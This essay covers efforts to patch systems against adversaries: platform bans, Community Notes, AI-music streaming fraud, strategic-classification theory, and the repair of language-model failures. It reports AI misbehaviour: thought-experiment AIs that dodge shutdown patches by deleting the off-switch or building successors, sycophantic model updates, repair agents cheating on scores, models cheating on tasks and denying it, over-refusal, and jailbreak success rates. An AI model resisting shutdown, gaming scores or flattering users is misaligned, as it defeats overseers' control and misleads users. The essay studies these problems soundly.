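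When The_Donald and Incels moved off Reddit, daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. The number of active users fell even more steeply. Those who moved posted more than the typical member had on Reddit, because the most active members were the most likely to move. The 8,651 people with the same username on both of The_Donald's sites posted less on average after the move.

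The drop in posts did not last, because the new sites grew quickly. Over the full 120 days, thedonald.win received only about 10% fewer posts than the subreddit had in the 120 days before, and incels.co received about 15% more. These totals include a few days that the researchers left out of the model because of spam or faulty data, and the protests after George Floyd's murder in May 2020 increased activity on thedonald.win. The loss of people lasted longer. The_Donald went from 80,002 participants to 38,510, and Incels from 18,088 to 2,270. The bans cut these communities off from most of their audience, but the remaining members soon posted about as much as the full membership had before.

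The_Donald's members also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the share that a classifier rated highly toxic rose by 42%. The same people became more toxic, so the increase was not only due to which members moved. Incels showed no significant change in toxicity. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh a smaller community against a more extreme one. That depends on whether recruitment of new members is more dangerous than the anger of existing ones, which post counts cannot show.

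### Community Notes

Deletion and demotion both require a platform to judge what is acceptable. Twitter, now X, tried to let its users make one of these judgements through Community Notes, which began as a small trial called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

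The software works out who usually disagrees from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. It models each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term absorbs support that comes from one side. The remainder is the note's helpfulness, which must exceed a threshold. Suppose 90 raters from one camp and 10 from the other judge two notes. The first note appeals to 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, or 82 raters in all. The second appeals to 70% of each camp, or 70 raters. A simple vote would choose the first note. Roughly speaking, the model gives each camp equal weight, so the first note scores 50% and the second 70%.

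Requiring support from both camps makes the vote rings that troubled discussion sites less useful. A hundred fake accounts that always vote the same way look like one camp, so their votes alone cannot get a note shown. An attacker would need accounts that had built up a record of agreeing with the other side.

Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, because withholding one side's support may be enough. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated raters and found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could suppress accurate, helpful notes. They did not show that anyone had done so on X. Honest partisanship can also suppress a correct note on a divisive subject, since raters on the side it embarrasses may never support it.

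Published notes seem to be good. In a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, medical researchers judged 97.5% entirely accurate. But few notes are published, and those that are often appear late. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that more than 90% of the 1.7 million notes written by March 2025 had never reached the public, though many did not deserve to. Published notes took an average of two weeks to appear in 2025, down from over 100 days in 2022.

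Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this delay reduces the effect of notes. They compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not, and found that a note reduced subsequent reposts by 46%, but reduced reposts over a post's whole life by only 12%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. If notes appeared instantly and worked equally well, they would prevent almost four times as many reposts.

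X has tried to speed up the process by letting AI programs write notes since July 2025, but people still have to rate them. Requiring raters to agree protects the system from manipulation but slows it down, so a lower threshold would probably make it faster but easier to manipulate. In 2025, Meta replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar system. Facebook had demoted posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it does not demote posts because of a note. A false post now keeps its ranking unless readers respond to the note by sharing the post less.

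### AI-generated music on Deezer

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has published unusually detailed figures on a recent form of fraud that uses AI-generated songs. Streaming services divide a pool of money among rights holders according to how often people play their music, so a fraudster can upload songs and have bots play them to collect a share. A single song with a million fake plays would stand out, but 10,000 songs with 100 plays each are harder to notice, and AI can generate that many songs cheaply.

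In January 2025, Deezer introduced software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. The early figures below come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and the later ones from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
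|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the same figures for uploads and streams in October 2026. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the 85% rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music makes up less than half a per cent of streams. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

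Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026 it said it would also delete any that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. It has also promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from a user's search results.

Deezer is losing badly if judged by the number of attempts, since uploads of AI tracks grew ninefold in 18 months. It has contained the harm, although AI tracks' share of streams has at least doubled since November 2025. AI is also not the main source of fraud on the site. Even if AI tracks make up 3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, the fake AI streams are about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the fraud. The rest involves music that people made or AI music that the detector missed.

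Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 tracks of each kind a day, it would let through about 180 AI tracks and mislabel fewer than nine human ones. That is far better than anyone can do with AI-written text, because music generators leave inaudible traces in the sound. The traces differ between generators, so the detector may not do as well with a new one.

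The rules also affect people who make AI music honestly. Deezer doesn't recommend any fully AI-generated track, even if nobody has faked its plays. Some listeners evidently like such music or don't recognise it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that, according to Deezer's data, 57% of people have some in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had none.

Deezer has less reason to hesitate over such patches than Facebook did. Fake plays bring it no worthwhile advertising and take money from the musicians its subscribers pay to hear. In this respect, Deezer is more like an email provider than a social network. Its success has not discouraged the uploaders, probably because music distributors send the same track to many services at once. Including Deezer costs a fraudster very little, even if the tracks earn nothing there.

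## Theories of when patching succeeds or fails, 2004 to 2020

Patching ended retaliatory ratings on eBay, contained email spam, and sent some of Reddit's banned communities to other sites. Two groups of researchers, working separately, have looked for general conditions that might explain such differences. Machine learning specialists modelled people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. They concluded that repeated fixing can eventually stabilise. Writers on AI alignment asked what a capable AI would do if its programmers forbade one bad action at a time, and concluded that the fixing might continue indefinitely. The groups disagree largely because they assume different opponents.

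### Filter and spammer as players

Anyone who trains a filter on last month's spam assumes that next month's will look much the same. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) replaced this assumption with a game in which each side chooses its best response to the other. The filter gains when it sorts messages correctly and loses when it makes mistakes, and it loses more for blocking legitimate mail than for letting spam through. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change made to it, so disguising a message is worthwhile only if the total loss is smaller than the gain from delivery.

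They tried this on a simple Bayesian filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. In one version, the simulated spammer lost one unit for each word it added and gained 20 units if the message was delivered. The filter adds up the evidence from each word, so the spammer's best reply is to add the words most indicative of legitimate mail first, until the total is no longer over the filter's threshold. If a message is 6 points over and each added word takes off half a point, 12 words are enough.

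Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed for such an opponent. When a message looks innocent, the filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer could easily have turned into it, and counts the probability of those messages as evidence of spam. A message with just enough innocent words to fall below the threshold therefore looks suspicious. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed.

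| Spammer's disguise | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

These results overstate how well the new filter would work, because the simulated spammer didn't know about it and kept disguising messages to beat the old one. The filter was also built on the assumption that every spammer who could profitably disguise a message would do so. Taken literally, its formula would let through an undisguised advertisement, because under that assumption a spammer would have disguised it. Many real spammers kept sending messages that filters had long been catching.

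Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. The filter's results alternated between two levels, and the two sides never reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy. When the spammer added an innocent word to many messages, the word became common in spam and the filter stopped counting it in a message's favour. The spammer then dropped the word, so it disappeared from spam and looked innocent again. Two rounds after first using it, the spammer used it again.

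The adversary-aware filter still did much better than the ordinary one in every round. A filter that retained information from earlier rounds might have ended the cycle.

### Publishing a rule that people will game

An operator can also try to anticipate gaming before releasing a rule. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) asked which rule to publish if everyone will see it and adapt. In their example, the number of books in a child's home is a good predictor of success at school, but if a school admitted students on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

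Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of gaming it is as simple as the price of books. The operator raises the threshold by the amount that people are willing to spend to meet it. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 30 books to any family. The school should require 80. A family with 50 books will buy 30 more, but a family with 49 would need 31 and won't bother. The school sorts every child correctly, even though the rule is public and many successful applicants have gamed it.

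However, every family with 50 to 79 books now has to buy some it doesn't need. If poorer families can afford only 10 extra books, their children need 70 at home already to get in. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that, in general, an institution that makes its classifier more robust to gaming also widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal this harm, since the school's decisions in the example can be nearly always right and still unfair.

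The method needs an estimate of what gaming costs, but a rough one may be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They guessed how much revenue a spammer would lose by making changes such as removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the guess was badly wrong and there was only a little gaming. When costs are more complicated, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

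Hardt and colleagues hoped such rules would reduce the need for secrecy, which Reddit and Hacker News rely on to protect their voting systems. Secret rules can leak, and outsiders can often work them out by watching which items pass.

### When retraining settles

Most operators collect new data, retrain the model, release it and wait for people to respond, which is simpler than solving for the best rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeating this process leads to a model that stops changing. They call a prediction performative if it affects what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

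Training a model means finding the version with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits the data. We can picture the loss as a bowl with the best model at the bottom. Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, *e*, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- Smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the bowl can change when the data or the model shifts by one unit.
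- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature that the bowl has anywhere. In a sharply curved bowl, a small change in slope barely moves the bottom.

Suppose the operator changes the model by one unit. The data then shift by at most *e*, which changes the slope of the bowl by at most *e*β and moves its bottom by at most *e*β/γ. If that is less than 1, each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the last. The condition is therefore

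*e* < γ/β.

When the condition holds, the model approaches a single stable point, where retraining produces the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition is missing.

Suppose a search engine favours pages close to a target length, and its operator keeps resetting the target to the current average. Writers produce 100-word pages when there is no target, and add *e* words for every word in the target once there is one. Measured in hundreds of words, the new average is therefore 1 plus *e* times the current target. The target is the operator's model, and the best model is the new average. If the loss is the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is exactly 1.

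| *e* | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | Approaches 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.368 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | Approaches 0.667 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Alternates forever |

With *e* = 0.5, the distance to the stable point halves each round, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. With *e* = 1.2, the stable point is at −5, which is impossible because a page can't have −500 words, and each round takes the model further from it. The last two rows describe people who move away from the model, as spammers do. The threshold depends only on the absolute value of *e*. At *e* = −1, the sequence alternates between two values, much as Dalvi and colleagues' filter did.

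Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using real credit records from 18,357 people. They assumed applicants could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. When applicants responded weakly to the scoring model, it stopped changing after a few rounds of retraining, but when they responded strongly, it never settled.

When retraining fails to find a stable point, a more sophisticated method might succeed. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that above the threshold, finding one is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the response is linear, as in the search engine example. The proof concerns the worst cases among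 models with many parameters. With a single parameter, as in that example, one line of algebra gives the stable point, −5. Operators can also increase γ by adding a penalty that keeps the model near a fixed value, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the desirable stable points.

A more serious limitation for arms races is that the theory assumes people always respond to a given model in the same way. When people discover a new exploit or gaming becomes easier, a contest that seemed settled can start again, as the contest over spam did in 2006.

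### Why a stable point may be a bad one

In the search engine example, the model settles at 200 words and predicts the average length perfectly. But without a target, writers would have used 100 words, so half of every page is padding. The loss measures only how well the model predicts length, not how much time readers spend.

Economists have discussed such predictions for almost a century. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If both range from 0 to 1, an unbroken graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two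 are equal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect the data, but accurate predictions are often undesirable.

A stable point can be bad even by the operator's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining leads to the worst model available. With one choice of numbers, the model is a single number *x* between −2 and 2, people's behaviour shifts to 0.75*x*, and the loss after they respond is −0.25*x*². Lower loss is better, so the best models are −2 and 2 and the worst is 0. An operator who starts at 2 retrains on the current data, finds that 1.5 fits them best, and expects the loss to improve from −1 to −1.125. Instead, the loss rises to −0.56 after people respond to the new model. The next round moves the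 model to 1.125 and the loss to −0.32, and further retraining moves the model towards 0.

The sensitivity here is 0.75, below the threshold of 1, so retraining settles, in line with the theorem. Each new model fits the current data best but then does worse than the one it replaced. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears nothing that contradicts their opinions. An operator who checked only whether the model had stopped changing would wrongly conclude that the patches had worked.

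Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss changes slowly with the data, but in this example their bound on the distance is too large to rule anything out. A better approach is to estimate how people will respond and choose a model with that in mind. The danger is that an operator can also reduce its loss by changing people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "steering", as opposed to learning. For instance, a video site could make its recommendations more accurate by pushing viewers towards more predictable tastes.

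### Patch resistance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, considered a different opponent, an AI that looks for the best way to reach its goal. He calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes will probably make it reappear in another form. Such a problem may still have a solution, but programmers won't find it by blocking each bad behaviour as they see it. *patch resistant* gives the example of an AI that its programmers want to be able to switch off.

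| Programmers' patch | AI's next plan |
|---|---|
| Write a shutdown function | Delete the function |
| Penalise deleting or blocking it | Let it run, then restart |
| Penalise operating after shutdown | Build another system to carry on its work |

The AI in this story avoids shutdown because it can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Alignment researchers call this a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning one that helps achieve many different goals. Each patch blocks one method of avoiding shutdown but leaves the AI's reason for avoiding it in place, so the next-best method is likely to resemble the one just blocked.

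The second source of patch resistance is that human values are too complicated to list. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that heroin produces happiness more efficiently. The programmers penalise giving people heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They ban every known drug, and it considers inventing a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and later to advertise the drug so that people take it voluntarily.

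The programmers block that too, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. All seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will. It then thinks of altering human brains to produce their own opiates, which no patch covers. The AI had behaved well only because it could not yet think of another way around the patches. This is why Yudkowsky expected patches that worked on one system to fail on a more capable one.

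Arbital gives three conditions for this to happen:

- The AI searches for actions that lead to its goal, so a similar action can take the place of a blocked one.
- The range of possible actions is too rich for anyone to check them all.
- The programmers cannot define exactly what they value.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If programmers forbid a player to use the centre square, they can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many possibilities to check this way, but it fails the third condition, because a program can recognise checkmate exactly. The same reasoning explains why some patches to websites eliminated an exploit. eBay's software let sellers give buyers only one rating, so sellers had no similar rating to try instead. By contrast, when brand owners acted against the sale of their products advertised through spam, some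 pharmacies switched to generic drugs.

Arbital's preferred remedy is to give an AI a list of permitted kinds of action instead of an ever-growing list of forbidden ones. eBay's rule worked this way, though a seller needs far less freedom to rate a buyer than an AI needs to be useful.

In the page's comments, a reader called Paul agreed that the design in the story was hopeless, and for that reason doubted that sensible people would build it. He argued that nobody should ask an AI to maximise a crude goal subject to a list of exceptions, so the story was mainly an argument against AI with explicit goals. The page's author replied that other designs would probably also end up maximising something over a rich range of options. They disagreed more about what kind of AI people would build than about patching, and neither could settle that question by argument.

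The happiness and shutdown stories are thought experiments. A reader of a later post offered a real case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which found new strategies in a naval wargame after rule changes had blocked its earlier ones. Tests on language models came much later.

### Learning what patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested that an AI might treat patches as examples to generalize from. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase, and they forbid that too. After a few such patches, a robot that looked for what they had in common could conclude that it should not break any vases.

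Armstrong's main hope was more ambitious. He wanted an AI to work out from patches such as "don't break vases", "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether an AI could do this, or whether it would instead learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

Readers of the post disagreed about how well such learning would work. One pointed out that image-recognition networks tend to learn simple patterns that extend to new pictures, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest explanation is sometimes wrong. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the evidence as well as "do what they want", and may be easier to learn. A third thought the vase patches were unrealistically narrow, because a child scolded for breaking a white vase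 doesn't then break a blue one.

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) developed the idea further. He argued that a programmer who says "avoid X" also reveals something about what people value, and that the AI should allow for how incomplete such instructions usually are. In his example, a robot loses 1 point for every turn it takes to reach a goal and 100 points for running over a baby. If that is all it knows, it will crush any vase in its way. Suppose it instead estimates from examples that people value one in six unknown objects, at 10 points each. It then loses 1.67 points on average for running over an unknown object, so it should take a one-turn detour to avoid the object but not a two-turn detour.

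The robot can also correct for people's overconfidence. Suppose its programmers first say that one object in twelve matters, then revise this to one in nine and finally one in six, when the true figure is one in three. If the robot has learned that they always underestimate, it can go straight to one in three. The average loss then rises to 3.33 points, which makes a detour of three turns worthwhile.

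This works because the programmers were wrong about a quantity they had already thought of. Wei Dai asked Armstrong in the comments how an AI could detect a kind of value that people had left out entirely. Armstrong conceded that this part of the proposal was "more aspirational" than worked out. Wei Dai also argued that an AI pursuing an approximate version of human values could waste enormous resources, and might resist correction, unless people could still shut it down. Avoiding these outcomes would then depend mostly on shutdown, one of the problems that Yudkowsky considered patch-resistant.

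Learning from examples helps a system handle cases that individual patches miss, but opponents can still search for cases that the system gets wrong. Spam filters and Wikipedia's bots had already switched from handwritten rules to learning from examples, with good results. But the filter that missed all 481 disguised messages in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment had also learned from examples.

### Limited responses and thorough searches

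The two bodies of theory differ in how much a small change to a rule can alter behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem applies only when behaviour changes at most in proportion to the change in the rule. In the happiness story, adding one drug to the list of banned drugs switches the AI from one plan to another. Sensitivity is then effectively infinite, and no choice of loss can bring it below the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the model is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable point exists.

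Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) showed in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly rational people would also produce sudden jumps. People who know the cutoff and find it worth the effort to reach will stop exactly there, and everyone else won't try. Scores should therefore pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. But Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that this often doesn't happen. American credit scores in 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for loans on good terms. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants gain customers from the extra half star and can post fake reviews.

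They found one clear exception in New York's high school exit exams, where scores jumped at the pass marks because teachers were raising students' marks so that they would pass. The jumps disappeared after the authorities reformed grading in 2012. The teachers knew the exact cutoff and controlled the score, whereas a restaurant that buys reviews can't be sure how many will avoid removal or what honest customers will write.

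Jagadeesan and colleagues also proved that if people aim slightly off target, as they do in reality, their combined response becomes smooth and stable points exist again. So repeated fixing settles partly because people game the system imperfectly. An AI that searched its options thoroughly would be more like New York's teachers, and the alignment writers' assumption would fit it better than it would fit a language model that only occasionally finds an exploit by chance, which would be more like Yelp's restaurants.

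The theories also differ about what happens after a failure. Retraining can approach a stable point only because the operator can always retrain again and a bad model does limited harm before it is replaced. In the happiness story, patching ends when the AI becomes able to prevent it, a power that people who game websites have never had.

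## Fixing language models after release, 2022 to 2026

AI developers can still retrain, restrict or withdraw a language model, whereas the programmers in the happiness story lose that power.

A language model first learns from an enormous body of writing to predict text. Its developer then shapes its behaviour in post-training, which usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program that tests code, another language model, or a formula that combines several signals.

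A round of patching begins when users complain about a failure or testers provoke one. The developer then has several options:

- Rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.
- Add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers.
- Train the model further, with examples of better behaviour or a different grader.
- Withdraw the new version and bring back the old one.

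Before releasing the updated model, the developer tests whether the failure is gone and whether anything else has got worse. SpamAssassin's developers could delete one rule without changing the others, but a language model has no separate rule for each behaviour. All its answers come from the same billions of numbers, so training that corrects one behaviour can change others.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

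In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

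Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Several small increases in the weight of users' ratings could therefore reverse the result, even if each looked harmless on its own.

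None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied largely on users' approval, which had also distorted the training. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the figures looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

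OpenAI already had a rule against flattery, but no launch test checked whether the model followed it. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's written specification for its models has an entire section on the subject.

Many users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI had started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was much faster than SpamAssassin, which took years to catch one common type of spam. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people.

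OpenAI then added sycophancy to its launch tests and said that behaviour problems could now block a release, even if the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes make a repeat less likely, but OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use. Restoring the old version also did not make future models less inclined to flatter, and reducing that tendency has turned out to be hard.

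### Automated repair of ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave much of the repair work to AI agents. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures, using small open models. Each agent read the research literature and proposed a way to train the model. Another AI checked the code for rule-breaking, the training ran for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions, and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

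In one such patch, aimed at deception, the agent wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would get 40%, but a method that closed 80% of one and none of the other would get zero.

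| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
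| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The repairs also worked beyond the tests the agents were optimizing for. For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on an extra test that the researchers held back, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then used an audit called Petri, in which another AI invents situations to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation. The patched models did better in almost every case.

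The improvements varied widely, however. On Petri's scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the selected method for prompt injection improved the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The selected method for deception improved it only from 7.5 to 5.7, although it had done very well on the ordinary tests. A method from the middle of the deception ranking scored 5.4, no worse than the selected one. Beyond the middle of the ranking, the agents seem to have been raising test scores without making the model more honest, as Goodhart's law would predict. Chen and colleagues caution that they audited too few methods to be sure.

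Using several tests at once seems to have been essential. When agents working on jailbreaks tried to improve scores on only one test, scores on the others barely changed on average. In a similar run on prompt injection, the best method closed 71% of the gap on its one test and 69% on another, but it barely helped on a third and worsened results on a fourth.

Adding examples of good behaviour, the simplest way to retrain a model, closed at most 6% of the gap for sycophancy. The agents closed 19% when they could also train the model to match the answers of a frozen copy of itself, such as those it gave when nobody was pressing it to agree. With no restrictions, they closed 26%. These figures come from one small model and one run of each kind.

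### What the repairs cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten probably isn't. The model that agents had patched for reward hacking also lost 10 points in arithmetic.

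A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In two week-long runs, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Fixing one kind rarely made another much worse, and 141 of the 227 attempts on the larger model improved all ten. On the smaller model, the attempt with the highest combined score reached 48%, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best attempt they accepted reached only 22%. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on that model. A developer who counted only harmful answers would have missed these false positives.

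Automated patching is cheap. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose their own methods. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures studied, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also had to be watched. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

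The approach may work on much stronger models too. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After 60 hours, the best result, which needed only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been trying to improve the score on that audit, so it might not have come as close to the released version on a different one.

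### Comparing how often models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models already on the market. One test measures how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

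The table combines figures from Gray Swan, Faisal, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
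| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures show that a highly capable model need not cheat often, at least in situations like these, but they don't show that patching is the reason. The models differ in size, training data and much else, and a developer might get a low rate by removing faulty graders before training rather than by correcting the model afterwards. To measure a patch's effect, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it. Google's rates come closest to a before-and-after comparison, since Gemini 4 Neon is newer than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google's Flash models are also smaller and cheaper.

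OpenAI's models may have improved greatly within a year. Earlier in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. But METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, and models can behave very differently across kinds of task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most denied it when asked. A low average can also hide rare but serious failures, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

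Safeguards against deliberate misuse also fail sometimes. In Gray Swan's tests involving biological weapons, a single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time.

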